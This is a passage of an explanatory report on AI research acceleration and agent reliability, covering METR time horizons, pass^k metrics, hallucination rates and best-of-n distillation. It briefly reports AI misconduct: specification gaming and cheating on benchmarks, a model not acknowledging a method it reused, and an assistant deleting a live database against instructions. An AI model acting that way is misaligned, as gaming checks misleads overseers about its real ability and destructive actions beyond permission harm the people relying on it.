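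Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speedup for researchers. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If each used to contribute half and the growth of computation has not changed, better methods must now arrive three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

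Researchers also need computation for experiments. Suppose labor and experiment computation matter equally, so that

rate of new methods ∝ √(labor × experiment computation)

Without extra computation for experiments, making the rate two to three times as high takes four to nine times as much effective labor (2² to 3²). Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

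If that guess is right, people do only a small part of what they used to do. Even if AI did the rest instantly, a tenfold speedup would require the human part to take no more than a tenth of the original time. That would leave little time for people to choose and interpret experiments, unless AI is already helping with these tasks too. But the estimate rests on a simple model and an uncertain starting figure.

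Two differences help reconcile the acceleration with the failed research projects. A researcher at Anthropic can correct an agent after an hour, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could follow a bad plan for six days. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

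### Leads from brain cells

In biology, a large group of AI agents can interpret existing data in minutes, though testing the interpretation takes much longer. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published in October 2026, describes a project with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a research institute in California. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. The agents analyzed how the cells responded, searched the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms that could explain the responses.

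The run used 1,946 agents and took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimated that people working through the same steps in order would need months to a year, but no human team did the work for comparison. Biologists who didn't know which system had written which report preferred the group's explanations to a single agent's 75% of the time. They considered novelty, supporting evidence and whether an idea deserved follow-up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI*, points out that this measures preference rather than accuracy.

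The laboratory work behind the project produced the data that the agents analyzed, but no experiment has yet confirmed any of the mechanisms they proposed. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) adds that the preprint does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity. If the agents' leads turn out to be right more often than those biologists would have picked anyway, the project will have saved expensive experiments; otherwise, it will only have added to an already long list of things to test.

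### Too few attempts, weak ideas or poor judgment

A system can fall short of experts because it makes too few attempts, because its ideas are weak or because it cannot tell which of them are working. Only the first problem is easy to fix by spending more, and the studies test it least. Kirgis and colleagues gave each project a large budget, but one failure on each of two projects is weak evidence of what a hundred attempts would achieve. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each project would fail at both 81% of the time. However, a second model made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the failures were not just bad luck. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

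Speed contests help separate weak ideas from errors of judgment, because automatic scoring leaves less room for misjudging results. In one contest, the goal is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. In a similar contest for language models, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, people contributed deep improvements such as Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that cut training time by 21%. Weak ideas are therefore a limitation, but the difference between Fable and the older models suggests that this limitation shrinks as models improve.

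InnovationEval offers a more direct test, because some newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training and so did not need to invent it. They still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial version of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method and had the means to test it, but it drew the wrong conclusion from several disappointing experiments and gave up.

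METR saw a similar weakness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In June, the model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no earlier public model had (METR, 2026). But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In its later evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) describes using both an automatically scored contest and Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

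Hong's finding that models prefer their own work is the clearest evidence that they judge poorly, because they already had the better human work in front of them and only had to recognize it as better.

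## Whether success on the best attempt becomes reliable skill

One correct proof is enough to settle an open problem, but an agent that issues customer refunds needs to get nearly every attempt right, because each one moves money. As the number of attempts k grows, coverage (the chance that at least one succeeds) rises, while all-k success (pass^k, the chance that all k succeed) falls.

### What an average of 90% can hide

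If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs at every task and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a task is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half also averages 90%, but its chance of eight straight successes, averaged across tasks, is (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or about 58%. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, its average and its chance of eight straight successes are both 90%.

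| Where the failures lie | Average for one run | All of eight runs succeed | At least one of three runs succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs on every task | 90% | 43% | 99.9% |
| 20% of runs on half of the tasks | 90% | 58% | 99.6% |
| Every run on a tenth of the tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent with a blind spot has the highest all-8 success, and it is easy to work with if the user knows which tasks not to give it. But extra attempts don't improve its results. The agent that fails at random would be very frustrating to use unsupervised, but with three tries and a perfect checker it would almost never fail.

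To estimate all-k success for one task, researchers run it n times, count the c successes and compute

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

All-k success is the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes. *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to be more reliable, uses this measure. Estimates for a single task vary widely. With ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 100% if all ten runs succeed and 20% if nine do, so it needs to be averaged over many tasks.

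*SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing all-k success by single-run success. For k = 8, the ratio would be 0.48 for the agent that fails at random and 1 for the agent with a blind spot.

### Repeated runs in customer service

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced all-k success for agents that serve customers of a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows the company's written rules and uses tools to change a database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its all-8 success in the shop was below 25%. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that the simulated customer's messages also change from run to run, so some of the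 variation comes from the customer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents' reliability improved much less than their accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

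Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Scores were low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways. A weak model can also score well by failing the same tasks every time.

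The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose. Some models had much more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one kind of agent software on each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which models released in autumn 2026 have overtaken.

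### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running an agent six times on each software task, fitting a curve of success against the time a human expert needs, and finding the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that for GPT-5 these were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% length is less than a fifth of the 50% length.

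METR also looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would mostly have helped with the mixed third.

Four months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run, so this pair of models may be an exception. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis covering 228 tasks and 26 models, suggests one reason. It found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger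 step than going from 3 minutes to 30, and both models' 80% horizons were close to 30 minutes, where tasks start getting steadily harder.

METR's test can no longer measure the most capable models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its version 1.1 tasks, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol changed enormously depending on how it treated cheating.

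In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models must design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their evaluations useful. Greater consistency would not help an agent on a task like that, because even its best attempts fail.

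METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It would also require many runs, because an agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

Figures from real work are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compares results for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

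METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and real work often has neither, so we should expect some gap. But an 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to act on, even a perfect agent can barely reach 80% at any task length. The internal figures are good evidence that people cannot yet hand over hours of ordinary work without checking it, but weaker evidence of how often the models fail at well-specified tasks.

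### Knowing when an attempt has failed

An unreliable agent does less damage if it reports its failures, because the user can then run it again or do the job some other way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures a similar behavior with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

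Leading models differ widely on this measure. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, or about 57% of those it did not get right. A model that answered only 40% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would be wrong on 2.4% of all questions. Someone who can't check the answers might prefer the second model.

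The rate can change quickly between model generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The test has dropped some easy questions since November, so the figures from the two months are not strictly comparable. Guessing therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model, not only on its knowledge.

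Answering factual questions is still very different from agent work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had succeeded. They distinguish calibration (succeeding on about 80% of the tasks where the agent reports 80% confidence) from discrimination (reporting more confidence after successes than after failures). An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the failures.

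Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, the ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Retrying depends on discrimination because the system has to identify which attempts to repeat.

### When extra attempts make a system dependable

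An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task has a 0.4% chance of succeeding eight times in a row without retries. If an exact checker lets it try up to four times on each occasion, it succeeds on about 94% of occasions and has about a 60% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. With up to ten tries, that chance rises above 99%.

Success on the best attempt can become reliable skill when the check is exact, the attempts fail in different ways, and a failed attempt does no harm. Writing a program in an isolated test environment often comes close to meeting all three conditions. The system can discard a broken program, and the next attempt may well avoid the mistake.

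Repeated sampling doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt. If it misreads a clause in the airline's refund policy, it may do so every time, and a second copy acting as checker will probably approve the result. GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of the 250 security repairs in *CWE-bench* and failed all four on 68 of them. A fifth attempt might have solved some of these, but many probably needed a different model or a person.

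Repeated attempts are more dangerous when actions can't be undone, because they make a rare accident more likely as well as a rare success. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting something important on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In their tests on τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models broke the rules much less often than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare.

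Developers can sometimes make failures harmless by letting the agent work on a copy of the database and applying only the version that passes, but they can't do this with an email that a customer has already read.

### Training the best of many attempts into one

Developers want a model to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer that a scoring model would select from n attempts (best-of-n), because drawing n samples for every answer takes a lot of compute (*Faster WIND*, 2024). *BOND* (2024) trains the model to produce each answer as often as best-of-n would select it. Best-of-n selects the lowest-scoring answer only if all n attempts produce it. If that answer has a 10% chance on one attempt, best-of-4 selects it one time in 10,000, and a model that matched best-of-4 perfectly would produce it at the same rate on a single attempt. That model would also copy the scoring model's mistakes.

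Whether training achieves this in practice varies from task to task. The most direct comparisons come from robot control, where a scoring network chooses among proposed movements. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compared best-of-n with a policy trained to produce a high-scoring movement in one step:

- On a task called Square, the one-step policy eventually matched best-of-n at 96%, but it took about twice as much training.
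- On Tool Hang, best-of-n reached 91%, and the researchers found no setting that made the one-step policy work.
- On a puzzle, the one-step policy peaked at about 30% and then got worse, while best-of-n kept improving to 40%.

Best-of-n chooses only among movements that the original policy proposes, so it stays close to behavior seen in the training data. A policy trained directly on the scores is not limited in this way and can drift towards movements that the scoring network scores too highly.

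*FASTER* (2026) tried the simpler approach of training a policy to imitate the highest-scoring movement, but this also did substantially worse than selecting at run time. The paper attributes this to the scoring network changing throughout training, which keeps changing the movement the policy should imitate.

Working in rounds gives a policy a fixed set of examples to learn from each time. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), a robot policy proposes 100 movements at each decision, and a simulator and a scoring network pick the best. The system collects demonstrations from 1,000 new problems this way, trains both the policy and the scoring network on them, and starts the next round with the improved versions. AlphaZero learned from its own search in a similar way.

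Robots are an imperfect guide to language models, but NVIDIA's results from programming contests show a similar pattern. After training, its small model scored higher with one attempt than it had with 200 before training, and extra attempts still raised its score. Whether or not training creates new skill, it can bring a model's ordinary attempts much closer to its previous best, but selecting among several attempts usually still improves the result.

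### Experts make mistakes too

Experts in every profession sometimes fail. People with PhDs in the relevant field answer 65% of GPQA's hardest graduate-level science questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. METR's task lengths don't reflect human failures, because METR averages only the times of the people who finished. A "two-hour task" takes successful experts about two hours, but others may have failed at it.

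Organizations get dependable work from fallible people by having someone else check it. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a reviewer finds and fixes 80% of the errors, 98% of the finished work is correct. If the reviewer shares most of the expert's misconceptions and finds only 20% of the errors, 92% is correct. Agents can also review each other's work, but copies of one model are likely to share misconceptions and miss many of the same errors.

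Standards are far stricter where failure can kill people. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to meet set levels of consistency and safety before companies let them act alone. They note that programming assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with that kind of review but unacceptable without supervision. Their experiments included no human workers, so the consistency of trained customer-service staff on the same tasks is unknown.
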